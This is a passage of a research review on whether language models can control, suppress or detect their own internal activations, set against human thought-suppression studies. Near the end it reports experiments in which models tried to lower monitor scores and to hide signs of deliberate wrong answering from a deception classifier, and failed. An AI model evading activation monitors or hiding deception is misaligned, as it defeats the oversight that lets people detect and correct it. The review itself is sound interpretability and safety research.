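This replication also read the activations in two other ways, including with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, each of which responds to a narrow kind of content. Features for blood were active when Gemma was thinking about blood and almost never active when it was told not to. However, the automatic method for choosing features was unreliable, and the researcher checked only a few by hand.

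A natural language autoencoder turns the activations at one token into a written description. When Gemma was copying a sentence about a sunset and thinking about blood, one description included the phrase "literary meditation on blood and mortality". Another language model scored how clearly each description referred to the target, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.4 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned the word. With cosine similarity, the same effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between unrelated words, so a small effect on that measure can reflect how crude the measure is.

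When told to think about a word, Gemma miscopied 712 of 2,500 sentences, usually by working the word into them. When told not to, it miscopied four, all of which mentioned the forbidden thing or something close to it. When bread was forbidden, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." Gemma had treated an instruction about thinking as an instruction about writing, and it must have used some representation of bread to identify which words to replace.

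Lindsey saw no pattern in where the word was strongest, but in Gemma it was strongest at tokens such as "the" and "of", which it could plausibly follow. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". This supports the suspicion that researchers are partly measuring the model's readiness to say the word.

The November 2026 study of images, *Did I See It or Think It?*, extends the result to a new task but uses the same model, Gemma. In addition to vectors made from text, the researchers made vectors from Gemma's activations while it processed pictures of each object. In layers 37 to 53 of 62, "imagine" produced a closer match to the picture vectors than "do not think" for 85–93% of objects. So the instruction affects more than a representation of the printed word. But the picture vectors provide only partly independent evidence, because they and the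 text vectors grow more alike in later layers.

### A benchmark of activation control

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The models copied 50 sentences while following instructions about ten concepts, such as bread. The researchers used concept vectors like Lindsey's, but scaled them to length one and measured their dot product with the activations instead of cosine similarity, so longer activations counted for more.

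Most of their measures use a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it.

The standard deviation is how much the measurement typically varies between sentences. Suppose the bread measurement averages 10 with no instruction and has a standard deviation of 2. If "think about bread" raises the average to 30, d′ is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10. If "do not think about bread" lowers it to 9, d′ is (9 − 10) / 2 = −0.5, which the researchers record as a suppression score of 0.5.

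The six measures are:

- **Engage:** how far "think about X" raises the concept above its level with no instruction.
- **Suppress:** how far "do not think about X" pushes it below that level.
- **Dial Rank:** whether thinking "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 4 puts the concept's strength in the right order. A score of 1 means a perfect order.
- **Temporal Control:** whether the concept is concentrated at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence when the instruction asks for it there.
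- **Coverage:** the Engage score for the type of word, such as nouns or punctuation, where the concept is weakest.
- **Layer Targeting:** whether the concept is concentrated in a particular layer when the instruction names one.

The table gives the highest-scoring model, the lowest-scoring one, and Gemma 4 31B, which suppressed concepts best.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 120B |
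|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 13.96 | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| Suppress | 0.43 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Dial Rank | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Temporal Control | 4.82 | 2.32 | −0.22 |
| Coverage | 3.42 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Layer Targeting | 0.027 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| Overall score | 0.538 | 0.249 | 0.059 |

An Engage score of 13.96 means that the change is very easy to detect. It does not show that bread dominates the model's activations, because the strength of the bread concept varies so little across unrelated sentences that even a modest change would produce a high score.

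For the overall score, Kowalski and colleagues convert each measure to a scale on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They multiply the six results, take the sixth root, double it and subtract 1. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives

2 × (0.93 × 0.57 × 1.00 × 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.50)^(1/6) − 1 = 0.54.

A model with full marks on four measures and no control on Suppress or Layer Targeting would score 0.59, so Llama's 0.538 is close to the highest score possible without those two abilities.

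Llama 3.1 8B is one of the oldest and smallest models in the benchmark. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The post suggests that newer models may think in a form that these measurements miss, or that training in reasoning may have changed their thinking. So a low score might mean that the model has poor control, or that the concept vector no longer captures what the model is doing.

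### Intensity, timing and layers

Most models could adjust a concept's intensity on the numerical scale. Dial Rank measures the order of the levels and ignores the size of the steps, so a model whose four levels barely differ still gets a perfect score if they are in the right order. Verbal instructions worked less well than numerical ones. "Think intensely" strengthened the concept in some models but weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

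Models could also concentrate a concept in part of a sentence, most reliably at the end. One instruction was to think about the concept once in the middle and then stop, which is closer to a mental veto than anything in Lindsey's experiment. But the model knew from the start when it should stop, so it could have planned the whole sequence without noticing the thought. Models also often started too early or too late when told to start after the fourth word.

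No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer. A person told to think about bread using only one patch of cortex would presumably fail too. In a model, information also cannot travel from a later layer back to an earlier one, so a model that works out the instruction halfway through its layers can no longer put the concept in the first quarter.

Kowalski and colleagues also told Gemma 3 27B to think about a concept while differentiating and factoring polynomials. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder, but thinking about the concept did not make its answers worse. The concept generally remained stronger than with no instruction. The instruction's estimated effect declined slightly with difficulty, but the data were also consistent with no decline. Gemma was not told to avoid a concept during these problems, so they do not test Wegner's prediction that suppression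 fails under load.

### Why suppression scores were near zero

Apart from Gemma 4 31B, no model scored above 0.56 on Suppress, and several scored slightly below zero. These models could still have followed the instruction. The baseline is a prompt that never mentions bread, and a model copying a sentence about a train represents bread only weakly to begin with. To follow the instruction, a model needs to do little more than bring the concept back to that level.

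Even the small positive scores may mean little, because the researchers picked the layer where suppression looked strongest, and random variation alone would make some layer look good. Gemma 4 31B is more interesting because it suppressed concepts about as much as it raised them.

The benchmark had no prompt that mentioned bread without saying whether to think about it, so the score cannot show whether "do not think" suppressed anything. A mention alone might have strengthened the model's representation of bread, in which case the instruction cancelled that effect. Or it might have had no effect while the model copied the sentence, leaving nothing to suppress.

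### Control at different stages of training

Kowalski and colleagues also scored two Olmo models, whose developers release versions from different stages of training. The overall scores were between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.38 in the base models. The final scores were 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.40 for the 32-billion-parameter model. So most of the ability was present before the models learned to act as assistants, and, as far as the researchers know, no stage trained it directly.

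Learning to predict text could produce this ability because people often write about what they have been told to write about, and a model has to use the earlier request to predict such text well. The scores have no margins of error, however, so the small gain after the base stage may not be real.

### Why measures disagree about the same instruction

Gurnee and colleagues found that "don't think" left a concept in Claude's J-space about as often as a bare mention did, while "ignore" worked better. In the 14 open models, these prompts gave no more control than Lindsey's, as measured by average cosine similarity. These results come from different models and different measures, so they aren't directly comparable.

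Suppose a model copies ten tokens. Under "don't think", a concept has a strength of 0.30 at one token and 0 at the other nine. Under "ignore", it has a strength of 0.03 at all ten. The average is 0.03 in both cases, but if a concept needs a strength of 0.20 to rank first in the list of words, it appears once under "don't think" and never under "ignore". A researcher would conclude that the instructions work equally well if they averaged the strengths, but that "don't think" fails completely if they counted any appearance.

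In Gemma's written descriptions under "don't think", the average score per token was 1.2, but the highest score in each sentence averaged 10.3. The concept was absent from most tokens but appeared in a few. Both summaries are correct, but the highest score is more useful for finding a vetoed thought because it captures these brief appearances.

The J-lens and concept vectors also measure largely different parts of the activations. The choice between cosine similarity and the dot product can affect the result too. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, cosine similarity showed some of the forbidden concept remaining, but the activation vectors were also shorter, which brought the dot product back towards its usual level.

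The counting method cannot fully explain the difference, though. In 11 of the 13 open models that Kowalski and colleagues tested with the J-lens, the forbidden concept reached the top ten words on fewer than 10% of trials. They checked one layer per concept, which gives the concept fewer chances to appear than checking every layer, but they counted any place in the top ten, which is easier to reach than first place. Claude may be worse at suppressing a concept than many open models, or "Whatever you do, do not think about X" may work less well as a prompt than a plain "Do not think about X".

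### Forbidden words

Two other studies tested instructions not to mention something, which still allow a model to think about it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked three models to describe, for example, an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. They trained probes to detect the concept in the models' activations. The signal was strongest when the model was supposed to include the bear, weaker when it was forbidden to mention the bear, and much weaker when the prompt left the bear out.

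This ordering gives no sign that prohibition backfires. But the "mention" prompt told the model to include the bear, so the model was preparing to write about it. A bare mention might have produced a weaker signal than the prohibition did. The result also depended on which tokens were measured. The forbidden concept was prominent only in early layers at the last token, but it stayed prominent through nearly the whole network when the signal was averaged over all tokens, apparently including the instruction that named it.

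The researchers also described the forbidden thing without naming it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still detected it, so the effect does not depend on the model reading the name. But a description can also evoke the idea of a bear, so this does not rule out priming.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied distraction. They gave nine models prompts such as an instruction to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next. Their measure of rebound was

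log₂(probability after this much text) − average log₂(probability after the longest texts).

If the probability of "sheep" is 1 in 100 soon after the instruction and 1 in 800 after the longest texts, the rebound is 3, because the probability has halved three times.

The forbidden word was usually more likely soon after the instruction, and Mann and colleagues interpret this as ironic rebound. But a word that a model has just read is often more likely than one it read a thousand tokens ago, whether or not it was forbidden. The researchers describe a neutral prompt without the prohibition, but they mainly compare short and long distractions. That comparison cannot distinguish an effect of the prohibition from an effect of having read the word recently. The prohibition also stayed in force throughout, so this is not a rebound in Wegner's sense.

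They also report that rebound grows with longer distractions, but in eight of the nine models it had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractions. Text on a related subject produced the strongest effect. Distraction could explain this, but a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a likely next word anyway.

Their more useful experiment disabled attention heads inside Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound effect. Some heads made the word more likely and others made it less likely. So models can contain parts that suppress a forbidden word, at least when the task is to avoid saying it.

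### Three explanations

Lindsey suggests that the effect arises because a model marks text as deserving more or less attention. This fits well with the effect's presence in very small models and with Mann and colleagues' results, although those results concern saying a word rather than representing it silently. But a fixed mark on "bread" cannot explain how a model represents bread more strongly only at the end of a sentence. The attention a word receives also depends on the token attending to it, so later tokens would have to attend to "bread" more than earlier ones. To do this, the model must track its place in the sentence and what it was instructed to do.

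A second explanation is that the model stores a description of its task. It might represent something like "side topic: bread; strength: 3; when: at the end" and use this to produce the pattern that researchers measure. Similarly, a person can follow a recipe's instructions on when to add salt without monitoring how salty the dish is.

A third possibility is that the model controls the concept itself, directly raising or lowering how strongly it represents bread. The autoencoder features give this some support, since ordinary features for blood became active and not just features for following instructions. But a stored plan could activate those features too. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, covered in the next section, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on targets that were mostly not nameable concepts and found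 no control in seven of them. This suggests that the ability may depend on having a word for the target.

These explanations can all be true at once, since a stored plan could direct attention, which could then strengthen the concept. They differ most in what they imply about a concept the model is supposed to avoid.

### Whether avoiding bread means having less of it

A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* argued that to obey "don't think about bread", a model plausibly has to keep a representation the commenter called AVOID(bread). This could point in a very different direction from TOPIC(bread), the ordinary representation of bread. The benchmark's measurement of TOPIC(bread) would then fall even though the model still represented bread in another form. Likewise, "intensity 4" might produce EMPHASIZE(bread, 4) rather than just a stronger TOPIC(bread).

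The reply was that this was possible but within the spirit of what the test was meant to measure. A model might have one operation for thinking about bread and another for thinking hard about it, without being able to choose any level of intensity. Telling these two abilities apart would take finer tasks, or "some algebra of thoughts".

The commenter replied that it was then a stretch to call this a benchmark of how well models control their activations, because different prompts might just produce different representations of the task. The authors did not see a clear difference between the two. Models respond differently to instructions about their activations than to unrelated instructions, and the authors compared this to models' ability to rephrase their written reasoning on request. They thought that requiring a model to use the ability naturally while pursuing another task would test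 its inclination more than its capability.

The authors are right if control means only that an instruction reliably changes the activations. But the commenter's distinction matters for suppression. A man who spends dinner making sure he never mentions his brother's divorce is still thinking about it, even if he no longer pictures the courtroom. A low score for ordinary bread cannot show whether the same is true of a model.

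However, a model may not need to carry AVOID(bread) through the sentence, because it can attend to the instruction again whenever the instruction becomes relevant. The instruction is relevant when the sentence mentions bread, as in Gemma's "warm material" example, but not when the model is copying a sentence about a train. Researchers could look for AVOID(bread) by training a probe on prompts that forbid many different things, then testing whether the probe can identify a new forbidden concept at tokens where the ordinary concept vector is at its baseline.

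None of the three explanations requires a model to detect how strongly it is representing bread. Researchers could test for this ability by telling a model to think about bread at intensity 2, then adding some of the bread vector to its activations partway through the sentence. A model that regulates how strongly it represents bread should reduce its own contribution to compensate, while one that only follows a plan should overshoot the requested intensity.

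## Neurofeedback: controlling activations from feedback about them

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually named or described what a person or model should think about or avoid, so the instruction could prime the thought. Neurofeedback can avoid this priming. Researchers measure activity in a person's brain, show her a signal that rises and falls with that activity, and ask her to change the signal. In the strictest version, they never tell her what the signal represents.

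### Neurofeedback in people

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers first train an algorithm to predict from a person's brain activity how much she likes a face. She then looks at a face and a circle, and tries to make the circle as large as possible. The circle grows when her brain activity resembles the pattern that goes with liking a face, but she doesn't know that. She learns by trial and error, and afterwards the researchers can check whether she finds the face more attractive.

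Some people learn to control their brain activity through neurofeedback much better than others. *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*, which combines data from five such experiments, notes that the reasons are poorly understood. Someone who succeeds has changed her brain activity on purpose, but she may have no idea which thought changed it. Neurofeedback can therefore show control without showing that the person noticed what she was controlling.

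Other versions do tell people what to do. PsyPost's *High precision neurofeedback accelerates the mental health benefits of meditation* describes an experiment in which people meditated while a thermometer-like display showed activity in a brain region that became more active when their minds wandered. A comparison group watched a recording that did not come from their own brains, which let the researchers separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of meditating in front of a moving display.

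### Labelling sentences by a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. For each one, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens to get a single list of numbers, *h*, and measured how far it pointed in a chosen direction, *w*:

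*a* = *w* · *h*.

A sentence got the label 1 if *a* was above the median and 0 otherwise. The model then read up to 256 labelled sentences. The instructions described the label only as a score of "the activation of your brain" while speaking each sentence.

One direction best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

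Li and colleagues set the models three tasks:

- **Reporting:** give the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a new sentence that imitates label 1 or label 0.
- **Implicit control:** imitate a label while the researchers fill in a randomly chosen sentence, so that the model can change only how it processes the words.

Models reported labels more accurately with more examples. They did best on the morality direction, and better on the early principal components than on the later ones. They still did much worse than a simple classifier with access to all the activations.

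Control followed a similar pattern. It grew with the number of examples, was strongest for the morality direction, and was stronger for component 2 than for component 512. It also tended to increase in larger models and deeper layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range. When the researchers filled in the sentence, control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

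To estimate how many directions a model can control, Li and colleagues calculated

control precision = shift along the target direction / average shift along all directions.

If instructions aimed at component 8 shift it by 0.6 and shift the average component by 0.3, the precision is 2. Precision was above 1 for the components Li and colleagues tested up to number 32, and below 1 for numbers 128 and 512. They concluded that models can control somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than their activations have. In the final version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, they similarly conclude that models can monitor "only a small subset of their neural activations".

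The estimate is rough, because a precision just above 1 means the target moved only slightly more than everything else. The early components also usually moved more when the instructions targeted some other direction than when they targeted the components themselves, which is a reason to doubt that the model was controlling them.

### Whether a reader could guess the labels

You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. For a language model to have privileged access to a quantity, Aoki and colleagues require that the model can reliably work it out because its internal states encode it, and that someone who sees only the model's input and output cannot.

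Their example of a test that fails this standard is asking a language model to report its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Models can sometimes report it correctly. But a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting is, and a second model can guess the temperature just as well from the text.

Li and colleagues' morality labels have the same problem. Anyone who sees a sentence about helping a stranger labelled 1 and one about cheating on a test labelled 0 can guess the pattern and write another sentence to match. The principal components are harder to guess, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that the text predicts them too. They trained classifiers on the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers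 predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

Singh and colleagues also shuffled the moral and immoral labels before using them to find a direction, so the resulting direction had no clear meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. This fits the idea that models had been learning what the sentences meant. It is weaker evidence that models lack access to their own states, because activations may also vary little along an arbitrary direction, and Li and colleagues had already found such directions hard to report.

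Implicit control seems to be a better test because the model does not choose the words. But Aoki and colleagues point out that a model asked to imitate label 1 may prepare to write about kindness, and that this preparation could show in its activations while it processes the sentence it was given. Lindsey's aquarium experiment has a similar weakness.

### Hiding the target

Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the labelled examples. They told a model to answer with the same sentence 50 times while maximising a score. After each answer, they showed it the score, a number from 0 to 100 that a classifier computed from its activations to measure positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Since the sentence stayed the same and nobody explained the score, someone reading the conversation could not tell what the model was supposed to change.

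Each of four models did this with three kinds of score. The first rewarded activations that looked positive, acceptable or true. The second was 100 minus the first, so it rewarded the opposite. The third was random, like the recording in the meditation experiment. For sentiment, the models' middle-layer activations became more positive under all three scores, which means that much of the change did not depend on what the score rewarded.

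The researchers then compared the two opposite scores at the last turn. They ran 120 tests across models, layers and topics, half on activations and half on the model's own judgement of the sentence. In 45 tests, the difference was statistically significant and in the direction that control would produce. These included 24 of the 40 tests on sentiment and 8 of the 40 on truth. Results also varied by model, with 19 of the 30 tests on Qwen3 8B meeting both criteria, compared with 6 of the 30 on Qwen3 32B. Every effect was small, and Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had not shown reliable control.

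Forty-five results out of 120 are too many to be due to chance, since the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But some might have occurred because the scores read like praise or criticism. When the score rewarded positive sentiment, the general drift towards positivity raised it, and a run of high scores reads like praise, which could make the activations more positive still. When the score rewarded negative sentiment, the same drift lowered it, and low scores read like criticism, which could make the activations more negative. The activations in the two conditions would then differ as predicted, even if the model wasn't controlling them.

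### Separating the writer from the model

Baldelli and colleagues tested for privileged access more directly. In their first experiment, a model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score that came from either its own activations or another model's. If a model has privileged access to its activations, it should change its own score more than another equally skilled model can change it.

The researchers used 42 different scores, most of them based on directions or patterns with no obvious meaning. On their scale, 100 points covers nearly the whole range of scores that ordinary sentences get. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, while three other models barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so access to their own activations gave them no detectable advantage. They were good at learning from feedback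 which sentences to write.

In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence at every turn, so the models could not change a word. They told each model to maximise the score in some sessions and minimise it in others, and ran matching sessions with random scores. They calculated

effect = (real − random when maximising) − (real − random when minimising).

Suppose a model told to maximise the score averages 51 with real feedback and 50 with random feedback. When told to minimise it, the model averages 49.2 with real feedback and 50 with random feedback. The effect is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8 points.

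After 30 turns, three of the ten models showed an effect. Qwen3.5 27B had the largest, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6 27B at 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B at 0.4. The rest were within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining how the score worked made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma's effect at the last turn appeared only with the explanation.

This is the best evidence that a model can use feedback to change its activations when it cannot choose the words. Praise is a less likely explanation here, because most of the 42 scores had no obvious connection to sentiment. But the effects are tiny, and Baldelli and colleagues do not know what produces them. The comparison with people is also uneven, because human training can last for days and change connections in the brain, while these models had 30 turns and their weights stayed fixed.

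### Whether Claude can notice a planted thought

A person must notice a thought to veto it, and in neurofeedback she relies largely on the score to do so. Lindsey tested noticing separately in Claude. He told Claude that he could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added a concept vector, such as the one for "dust", to Claude's activations while it read and answered the question.

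A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injection did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result.

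In some failures, the injected word appeared in Claude's denial. With "ocean" injected, Claude once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters" injected, it began to deny an injection, wrote that its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd. Claude could have noticed the odd word by reading what it had just written, so Lindsey does not count such cases as successes.

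He also found that Claude could be wrong about its own intentions. When he inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into one of its answers, Claude later called the word an accident. If he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude apparently uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, so it can claim a decision it never made. A model that reports stopping a thought could be mistaken in the same way.

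### Noticing that something is odd without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most effective layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection on 53.9% of trials with usable answers, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% of such trials at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", regardless of which concept was injected.

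Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones often came later, after as many as 43 words. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The correct name comes out later because the injection keeps pushing the model towards that word.

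Some of the detections may not be real either. With many injection layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received a thought. Even in a setting where this bias toward saying yes was low, on 29% of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands. It still reported its own injections more often than that, so bias probably explains only part of the result.

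Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that models can identify the injected concept. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept had been injected, and 1.05 bits after the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to output the word for it, so a correct answer need not mean that the model recognised anything.

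### The circuit behind the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces a yes or no answer. They broke the activations into features, like the ones for blood in the previous section. Some features, called gates, are active by default and push the model towards "no". An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

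To test this, the researchers set the gates back to their normal levels while leaving the injection in place, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to the levels they have during an injection, without injecting anything, the model reported an injected thought on up to 25% of trials. With the gates at normal levels and the injection in place, the model could still name the concept fairly often if the researchers began its answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought, so detection and naming depend on largely different parts of the network.

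The base version of Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In Olmo, the ability to distinguish these cases appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. By contrast, Kowalski and colleagues found that most of Olmo's ability to control a named concept was already present in the base model. Detecting a concept and controlling one may therefore be separate abilities.

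Post-training also seems to keep models from reporting some of what they detect, perhaps because it teaches them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model also raised detection, from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

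### Whether models infer an anomaly from the prompt

Adding "bread" to a model's activations makes it predict text about bread. When the prompt is about something else, the mismatch might let the model infer that something is wrong without examining its own state. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that this could explain some of the detections but not all of them. People sometimes notice a daydream this way, when a paragraph makes no sense because they took in nothing from the page before. Discovering a stray thought indirectly could still help to stop it.

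Singh and colleagues pointed out that Lindsey's trials could not show whether a model had detected that someone altered its activations or only that something was unusual, because both were true on the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections on these trials too, even when they were told to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models were responding to anything unusual.

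Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate detection alone would not show introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector became unusually long, and it would often be right without representing its own thoughts.

An alarm of this kind might be enough for regulation if it led the model to drop whatever it was doing and return to its task. It would be less useful for vetoing a particular thought, since it would not identify which thought to stop. The failure words that appear in Claude when it is told not to think about something might be a more specific signal, if they depend on the forbidden concept.

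None of these experiments tested whether a model that notices a planted thought can get rid of it. Lindsey kept adding the vector at every token until the answer was finished, so Claude could not end the thought at its source. Researchers could stop the injection partway, ask the model to clear its mind on some trials and to carry on as normal on others, and measure how quickly the remaining trace fades. If asking the model to clear its mind made the trace fade faster only when the model had noticed the injection, that would be evidence that noticing helps a model stop a thought.

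## Compliance or veto: what the experiments share and where they differ

Nearly all the experiments so far instructed the subject to think or not think about something, such as not to think of a bear or to imagine tennis. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave no such instruction in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked the language model Llama 3.3 70B ordinary questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and added an unrelated concept to its activations as it answered. Occasionally the model drifted off the subject, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to the question.

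The table compares this experiment with the earlier ones. A thought counts as "already on its way" if it would probably have occurred without any instruction about it.

| Experiment | Thought already on its way? | Who decided to stop it? | Measured directly? | Bare mention ruled out? | Lapse noticed and corrected? | Lasting effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White bear | Rarely | Experimenter | No, people reported it | Partly, in later versions | Noticed, sometimes corrected | Perhaps a rebound |
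| Not picturing an apple | Rarely | Experimenter | Partly, through vision and brain scans | No | Sometimes noticed | Not tested |
| Think/no-think | Often, because of the cue | Experimenter | Partly, through reports and brain activity | Yes | Probably | Some forgetting, of disputed size |
| Typing a new word association | Often, because of practice | Participant, for a bonus | No, inferred from response times | Yes | Probably | Not tested |
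| Patients told to relax | Yes, if they were imagining | Experimenter | Partly, through brain scans | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Freely cancelled movements | Probably (a movement) | Participant | Partly, through brain scans | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not tested |
| Lindsey: don't think about aquariums | Rarely | Experimenter | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gurnee and colleagues: ignore X, or don't think about X | Rarely | Experimenter | Yes | Yes | Perhaps noticed, not corrected | Not tested |
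| Gurnee and colleagues: avoid saying "France" | Yes, the sentence implies it | Experimenter | Partly, by deleting it | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kowalski and colleagues: do not think about bread | Rarely | Experimenter | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*: do not think about an object | Rarely | Experimenter | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati: don't mention a white bear | Perhaps, from the topic | Experimenter | Yes | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
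| Neurofeedback by Li and colleagues | No particular thought | Experimenter | Yes | No, examples hinted at the target | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neurofeedback by Aoki and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues | No particular thought | Experimenter | Yes | Mostly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lindsey: report a planted concept | Yes, he planted it | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Sometimes noticed | Not tested |
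| McKenzie and colleagues: answer despite a planted concept | Yes, they planted it | Nobody told the model to | No, a judge scored the text | Yes | Sometimes | For the rest of the answer |

People decided for themselves whether to stop in only two of these experiments, and one of those was about movements.

### The missing thought

Someone who has practised answering "ordeal" with "roach" will probably start to remember "roach" when she next sees "ordeal", whatever the experimenter has told her. If she keeps the word out of mind, she has prevented a recall that would otherwise probably have happened.

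When a model copies "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", aquariums are in its activations only because the instruction mentions them. If the model obeys an instruction not to think about aquariums, this doesn't show whether it can suppress a thought it would have had without the instruction.

The amount of suppression is a difference:

suppression = strength the thought would have had − strength it had.

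If a learned memory would have reached a strength of 10 but reached only 4, the person has suppressed it by 6. If the concept of aquariums would have reached only 1 without suppression, even a model with perfect control can suppress it by only 1, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. The near-zero suppression scores that Kowalski and colleagues reported could therefore come from models that suppressed the concept completely or from models that never represented it.

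Mentioning a concept gives a model something to suppress, so calling X irrelevant could lower X's rate in Claude below that for a bare mention. But Claude gets the instruction to disregard X in the same prompt that introduces it, so it may never take X up as fully as it does after a bare mention. A person, by contrast, has already learned "roach" before anyone asks her to keep it out of mind.

A forbidden concept also interferes little with copying a sentence. Kowalski and colleagues found that concepts were strongest at punctuation and at words such as "the", where they suspect copying leaves the model spare capacity. So the instruction is the only reason for the model to remove the concept.

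Researchers have also asked models to weaken an internal signal that the task itself produces. Baldelli and colleagues had eight models repeat sentences that would trigger a monitor, a classifier that reads activations. A truthfulness monitor, for example, was paired with a false sentence. They showed each model the monitor's score and asked it to raise or lower it. None learned to lower the score, although one learned to raise it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* describes a similar failure. Two Qwen3 models had to answer certain questions wrongly on purpose, and one prompt also told them to suppress the signs of deception in their activations. With that prompt, a classifier detected the deception about as well as it did without it, or better.

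These failures are only weak evidence that models cannot suppress thoughts. A person can't give wrong answers on purpose while forgetting that she is supposed to, and *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* predicts that a model could not hide a concept it needs for its output. Baldelli and colleagues supplied the sentence in their experiment, so the models did not need the concept to write it. But the models may have been unable to read a false sentence without registering that it was false. A fair test needs a thought that is present but that the task does not require.

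### Why avoiding "France" comes closest

Of the tests that gave an instruction, the avoidance experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the closest to a no-think trial. The sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it, so the strong answer Claude had to hold back came from the sentence rather than the instruction.

The experiment doesn't show a mental veto, because Claude avoided only the word and apparently used the idea of France to do so. A good player of the party game Taboo also has the forbidden word in mind the whole time. In a no-think trial, by contrast, the person has to put the idea itself out of mind.

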